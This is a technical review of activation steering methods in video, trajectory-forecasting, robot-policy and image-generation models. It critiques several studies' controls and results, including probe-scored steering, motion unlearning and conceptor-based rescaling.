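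### Building a steering vector

The usual recipe starts from two groups of examples, such as clips of slow and fast movement. The researcher averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(a | fast) − mean(a | slow).

While the model runs on a new input, the software adds a multiple of this vector to the activation at one layer:

a′ = a + αv.

The strength α sets the size of the push, and a negative α pushes towards slow.

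Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is a figure's speed plus the camera's speed, and the second is the camera's speed.

| Clip | Figure's speed | Camera's speed | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, camera still | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Slow, camera moving | 1 | 4 | (5, 4) |
| Fast, camera still | 3 | 0 | (3, 0) |
| Fast, camera moving | 3 | 4 | (7, 4) |

The slow clips average (3, 2) and the fast ones (5, 2), so v is (2, 0). Adding it to the first activation gives (3, 0), which is the activation for the fast clip with a still camera.

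However, v is a poor probe because it uses only the first number, which is 5 for one of the slow clips and 3 for one of the fast ones. A good probe has to cancel out the camera's motion, so it uses the weights (1, −1), which give 1 for the slow clips and 3 for the fast ones. But pushing the first activation along (1, −1) gives (2, −1). This raises the figure's speed from 1 to 3, as intended, but the camera now moves at −1. Pushing along a probe's weights can therefore add the unrelated variation that those weights cancel to the output. A probe can also find a direction that later layers don't use, and pushing along it then has no effect.

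### What a convincing result needs

A large enough push will change almost any model's output. Before concluding that a direction controls a property, a researcher should check four things:

- **Random directions.** A random push of the same size should have much less effect.
- **Specificity.** The push should change the intended property more than related ones.
- **Side effects.** The rest of the output should stay intact.
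- **An independent outcome.** Something other than the probe that supplied the direction should measure the change.

Passing all four shows that the model responds to the direction, but not that it relies on the direction in normal operation. Removal methods such as amnesic probing test for that reliance more directly.

### Measuring the change in video models

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) tried to change whether a video encoder, the 12-layer version of VideoMAE, treats an event as physically possible. Alam trained linear probes to tell possible IntPhys clips from impossible ones. The best probe, at layer 5, was right 70.1% of the time. Alam scaled its weight vector to length 1 and added the resulting steering vector to every token.

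The effect looks dramatic. Without steering, the probe called about 75% of the 72 test clips impossible. With a strength of 5 it called all of them impossible, and with a strength of −5 none. But the layer-5 probe that supplied the direction also scored the result. If w is the probe's weight vector and b its constant, a push at layer 5 changes the score by

[w · (a + αw/‖w‖) + b] − [w · a + b] = α‖w‖,

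whatever the clip contains. A strong enough push must therefore win over any linear probe, even on a network with random weights.

The test of which layers matter has the same flaw. Alam injected the vector at each layer in turn and found an effect for layers 0 to 5 and none for layers 6 to 11, which he takes as evidence that the physics representation is at layer 5 or earlier. But the scoring probe reads layer 5, which changes at later layers can't affect, so the result was certain in advance. Alam never injected a random vector. He only measured the angle between one random vector and the steering vector, which can't show whether the steering vector is meaningful, because a random vector has the same distribution of angles to every fixed direction. He proposes decoding the steered activations into video next, which would give an outcome that the probe doesn't determine.

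Joseph and colleagues steered the motion direction represented in a video encoder, then checked the result with a separate probe trained on different data. When they steered along about 20 directions, the angle decoded by this probe was within 11.9° of the target on average. With one to five directions, the error stayed above 50°. The change is therefore not specific to the probes that supplied the directions, but the check covers only what the encoder represents, not what it predicts.

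*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* reports an attempt to reverse the direction in which a ball rolls in a generated video. Kneifl and colleagues used a probe with separate weights for each token, which gave each token its own steering vector, and turned each token's activation part of the way towards that vector. They did this only while the latent was still very noisy, and only for starting noises that normally produce a ball rolling left.

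Pushing towards "right" reversed the ball more often in all three generators than adding "rolls right" to the prompt, which reversed it for 30% of the starting noises in Wan, 1.7% in CogVideoX and 4% in Open-Sora. Pushing towards "left", the way the ball was already rolling, never reversed it. This makes it unlikely that the push towards "right" worked just by damaging the video. However, neither control pushed in a random direction, which may disturb the video more than pushing towards the ball's existing motion.

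In the same experiments, probes on pooled activations read several physical quantities accurately, but adding a probe's single vector to all tokens failed to steer the video. Kneifl and colleagues could train accurate probes for the other quantities only on pooled activations, because token-by-token probes have too many weights for 200 clips. The rolling direction was the simplest property for which they found a usable vector. Open-Sora responded least to steering, although probes read its activations about as well as the other models' at low noise.

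### Steering forecasts of road users' paths

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2025) studied models that help self-driving cars predict where other road users will go. The models take in a road user's recent path, the map and the traffic lights, and return several possible future paths. They represent each road user as a position and heading on the map, with no limbs or joints, so the results may not hold for models of body poses.

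Taş and Wagner studied three transformers, Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR, each with 128 numbers per activation, on two large traffic datasets, Argoverse 2 and Waymo. They sorted the motions into classes by speed (high, moderate, low or backwards), acceleration (accelerating, decelerating or constant), direction (left, straight, right or stationary) and type of road user. They then trained linear probes alongside the models without letting the probes affect the models' training. For RedMotion on Waymo, the probes identified the speed class about 95% of the time, acceleration and direction about 80%, and the type of road user almost always. The models receive speed and acceleration as inputs, so these scores may mostly show that the encoder preserves what it is given.

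Taş and Wagner built a steering vector, which they call a control vector, by pairing examples with opposite properties, such as low and high speed, and subtracting their activations. They used the first principal component of these differences as the vector. During forecasting, they multiplied the vector by a strength τ and added it to the activations for every moment of the past path.

A second version refines the vector with a sparse autoencoder. It encodes both groups of activations, S⁺ and S⁻, takes the principal component of the differences between their sparse features, and decodes the result:

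V = W_dec · PCA(S⁺ − S⁻) + b_dec.

The autoencoder isn't needed during forecasting, so steering adds almost no computation.

Taş and Wagner also asked whether the forecast speed changes in proportion to τ, the strength of the speed vector. They varied τ, recorded the relative change in forecast speed up to 50% in either direction, and scored the curve in three ways. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. R² also depends on the vector's scale and is highest when a τ of −50 slows the road user by about 50%. The straightness index, borrowed from studies of animal movement, divides the distance between a curve's ends by the curve's length, so it equals 1 for a straight line.

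| Speed vector | Correlation | R² | Straightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component alone | 0.988 | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| Sparse autoencoder, 16 features | 0.982 | 0.770 | 0.958 |
| Sparse autoencoder, 128 features | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| Sparse autoencoder, 512 features | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.984 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.986 | 0.383 | 0.991 |
| Koopman autoencoder | 0.991 | −0.057 | 1.000 |

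The Koopman autoencoder, which models how activations change over time, has the worst R², even though its response is the closest to a straight line. Its R² is low because of its vector's length, which multiplying by a constant would fix. Correlation is a fairer comparison because it ignores length, and by that measure the sparse autoencoder only slightly improves an already good vector. The best sparse autoencoder has as many features as the activation has dimensions, so its dictionary is smaller than usual for this method.

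The vector could produce a proportional response without being specific to speed. The plain speed vector lies only 11.5° from the acceleration vector and 10.9° from the pedestrian-to-vehicle vector. Taş and Wagner explain this overlap by pointing out that all three changes go with faster motion. Even so, adding the speed vector also shifts the model's representation from pedestrian towards vehicle, at about 98% of full strength (the cosine of 10.9°).

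They had expected the sparse autoencoder to make the vectors more distinct, but five of the six angles between vectors became smaller. The formula may contribute to this because it keeps the constant b_dec, which would cancel if one subtracted two decoded activations. Every vector therefore includes the same offset.

The strongest test measures the accuracy of the forecasts. Taş and Wagner altered Waymo's recorded future paths so that road users moved at about half speed, and left the past unchanged. The table compares RedMotion's forecasts with these slower paths. The first error is the average distance between the slower path and the closest forecast, and a miss means that no forecast ends near where that path ends.

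| Strength of the speed vector | Average error (m) | Misses (%) | Overlaps with other road users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 58.0 | 22.0 |
| −30 | 1.69 | 22.4 | 17.9 |
| −50 | 1.17 | 23.6 | 17.4 |
| −70 | 1.81 | 30.2 | 18.9 |

The outcome doesn't depend on any probe, and the fall in overlaps suggests that steering did no obvious harm to the forecasts. But the researchers knew the shift in advance and chose a vector that corrects it. Keeping the first half of each original forecast and stretching it over the full time would undo the same shift without changing any activations. The main experiments also didn't test a random vector of equal length, so they don't show how much of the slowing other vectors would produce.

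In one comparison, the model with the more accurate speed probe also had the stronger correlation between steering strength and change in speed. The Waymo model had a probe accuracy of 94.5% and a correlation of 0.988, compared with 75.3% and 0.877 for a RedMotion model trained on Argoverse 2. Two models trained on different data are a weak basis for a general rule.

### Removing kicks and punches from generated video

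A company that offers a video generator may want to stop it from showing certain acts. In *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, Liu and Zhang (2026) first looked for a part of the generator Wan 2.1 where they could suppress one kind of motion without affecting others. They call this probing, although they intervened directly and trained no probes.

Wan receives its prompt through cross-attention in each of its 30 blocks. When Liu and Zhang set the verb's vectors to zero there, the target motion weakened for five of six verbs, as measured by X-CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a video matches a text. The score fell by 1.53 for "push" and 0.72 for "kick" but rose by 0.10 for "punch". When they instead weakened the signal that marks each frame's position in time, the whole video nearly froze, including the camera movement. The text channel is therefore the better target,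 although its effect varies widely between verbs.

Their method, MUTE, uses this channel to find a direction but applies the correction to the model's output, the velocity that each denoising step follows. At every step, the model runs once with the full prompt c and once with a prompt c̃ in which an average vector replaces the verb. The difference

d = v(c) − v(c̃)

estimates what the verb contributes. MUTE subtracts it from the velocity, five times over at the default strength but less where the difference is small, so the correction concentrates on the moving body. Classifier-free guidance comes afterwards and amplifies the correction along with everything else. The extra run makes generation about 47% slower.

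Across 20 motions on Wan, MUTE lowered the X-CLIP score by 1.24 on average. The best existing method tested, VideoEraser, lowered it by 1.09, and a negative prompt lowered it by 0.24. On CogVideoX, the average score fell only from 0.90 to 0.61, and the score rose for six of the 20 motions.

The controls make the claim of a specific direction less convincing. On five motions, Liu and Zhang compared MUTE with simpler changes:

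| Change to the output | Fall in motion score | Similarity to the original video (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| MUTE | 1.84 | 0.308 |
| The same without concentrating on the moving body | 1.97 | 0.310 |
| Using the run without the verb | 1.53 | 0.351 |
| Random direction of equal size | 1.19 | 0.508 |

A random direction achieved 65% of MUTE's effect while changing the video less. Running the model without the verb's meaning achieved 83% of it, so the extra strength adds fairly little. A video without the kick has to look somewhat different, but a similarity score of 0.31 means that much of the picture has changed.

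Seventeen volunteers also compared MUTE with VideoEraser. They preferred MUTE for suppressing the action in 57.9% of judgements and VideoEraser in 12.1%, and they clearly preferred MUTE for visual quality too. This is good evidence that MUTE is better than VideoEraser. The volunteers did not see videos from the random direction or from the run without the verb, so the study doesn't show how much the direction itself matters.

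### Steering robots towards success

Robot control has a clearer outcome, because a task such as opening a drawer either succeeds or fails. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered four policies, three built on VLMs and one, Diffusion Policy, that is not. In the VLM-based policies, a VLM processes the camera images and the instruction, and a second network, the action expert, generates the arm's movements. Miao and colleagues suspected that the action expert fails to use information it already has.

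They recorded 15 attempts at each task and saved the action expert's activations from successes and failures. Instead of adding a vector, COAST rescales the activations along different directions, using a matrix called a conceptor. If the activations have variance λ along a direction, the conceptor multiplies that direction by

μ = λ / (λ + 1/s²),

where s is a setting that controls how strongly it filters. A second formula combines the conceptor for successes with the one for failures. In the simple case where both have the same principal directions, each direction gets the weight

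c = 1 / (1/μ_success + 1/(1 − μ_failure) − 1).

Suppose s is 1 and a direction has variance 4 in successes and 0.25 in failures. Then μ is 0.8 for successes and 0.2 for failures, and c is 0.67. If the variance is 4 in both, c is 0.19. COAST then blends the weighted activation with the original. At a strength of 0.3, the direction that varies mainly in successes keeps 90% of its size, while the direction that varies equally in both keeps 76%. COAST therefore weakens the shared direction more.

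Using the same rescaling at every denoising step raised the success rate of the policy π0.5 from 43% to 76% on LIBERO-10, a set of long simulated kitchen tasks. Using a separate rescaling for each step raised it to 80%. Fine-tuning the policy on the same 15 attempts lowered the success rate by 3 percentage points. On three tasks with a real robot arm, with 15 trials each, COAST raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points on average.

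Miao and colleagues also ran the control that most steering studies lack. They kept the amount of rescaling but applied it along random directions.

| Intervention | GR00T N1.5 on 7 RoboCasa tasks | π0.5 on 26 MetaWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| COAST | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Adding the difference between average activations | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Rescaling along random directions | 0.58 | 0.55 |

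Each rate in this table is the best result for that task over a range of settings, with 15 attempts per setting, and that selection alone raises the score. A task with a true success rate of 50% would reach nearly 70% in the best of nine independent settings. But the results for random directions were also selected from a range of settings and were no better than the unsteered policy's, so selection probably doesn't explain COAST's gain. Adding the average difference produced less than half of COAST's gain on MetaWorld, although it did better than COAST on two of the ten tasks listed individually.

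Part of the improvement came from starting with weak policies. For MetaWorld and LIBERO, Miao and colleagues used versions from early in fine-tuning because fully trained ones rarely fail. But GR00T and Diffusion Policy, which were fully trained on RoboCasa, also improved, by 16 and 13 points, with a single rescaling for all steps.

The experiment meets the tests for random directions and an independent outcome, but "success" is a broad label. The rescaling could improve the grip, the timing or the aim, and we can't tell which from the success rate. To check for side effects, Miao and colleagues applied a version of the rescaling fitted only to successes to 18 tasks that the policy already did well. No task got worse, but they report only the best of six settings for each task.

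They also report that a conceptor fitted to one task often helps with another, and conclude that different tasks fail in some of the same ways. But some of the printed gains are impossible. For example, one LIBERO task with an unsteered success rate of 0.80 is reported to gain 0.67 from another task's conceptor, which would put its success rate above 1. The cross-task results need checking before anyone relies on them.

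### When the path between two states is curved

Implicit in edits of the form a + αv is the assumption that equal pushes have the same effect everywhere on a scale. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the image generator FLUX.1. The researchers chose properties with a natural order, such as age or hair curliness, and wrote prompts for five stages of each, such as from straight through wavy to coily hair. They generated all five pictures for a property from the same starting noise and compared what one block of the network added to its activations.

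Butt and colleagues found that the middle stages did not lie on the straight line between the first and last. When they pushed activations along that line, the picture stayed near the first stage for a while and then jumped to the last.

A fixed vector can miss an intermediate stage. Suppose the first stage is at (0, 0), the middle one at (2, 2) and the last at (4, 0). The vector from the first to the last is (4, 0), and half of it leads to (2, 0), which is 2 units from the middle stage. Following the path through all three stages takes a push of (2, 2) and then one of (2, −2).

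Their method, KANSteer, learns such a path. One function, e, finds where on the path an activation lies, and another, γ, gives the activation that belongs to each position. A push of size α then adds

γ(e(a) + α) − γ(e(a)),

which depends on the starting point. If the path is straight, this reduces to the usual αv. With the same training examples as a fixed direction, KANSteer raised a measure of whether the picture changes in the way the text describes from 0.108 to 0.170. It also reduced FID, a measure of how far a set of pictures is from a reference set, from 47.9 to 28.6.

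Some of the curvature may come from the prompts. "Middle-aged" may produce different clothes and settings than "young adult", so the five stages can differ in more than age. The jumps in the steered pictures are harder to dismiss, and they matter to anyone who wants to make a movement slightly faster or higher.

In Taş and Wagner's traffic model, forecast speed changed almost in proportion to the steering strength over the range they tested, so a straight direction can work well. But their curves measure only the output's speed, which means an activation could give the right speed and still be unlike any that the model produces for a real road user. Their acceleration vector seems to act less evenly. In the example they show, a strength of −20 produced strong braking, while 100 produced only moderate acceleration.

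### Human pose generators

None of the studies described here steers the activations of a model that generates human body poses. Ghorbani found some extra information about a jump's fall rate in MDM's layers but did not intervene on the model.

MDM would suit a test of whether steering can change the fall rate, because a program can measure the result without a second probe. The researcher would steer one layer during the early denoising steps, keep the random noise fixed, and compare the result with the effect of adding random vectors of the same size. The program could also check whether balance and foot contact had changed. Floating accounts for most of the variation in fall rate, so the steering vector should come only from real jumps. Otherwise, it might just turn floating on and off.

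Classifier-free guidance can change the size of a push, because it multiplies the difference between MDM's runs with and without the text. At a guidance scale of 2.5, a push that raises a foot by 1 cm only in the run with the text raises it by 2.5 cm in the guided estimate. If the push raises the foot by 1 cm in both runs, the foot rises by only 1 cm in the guided estimate. A random control therefore has to be added to the same run or runs as the steering vector.
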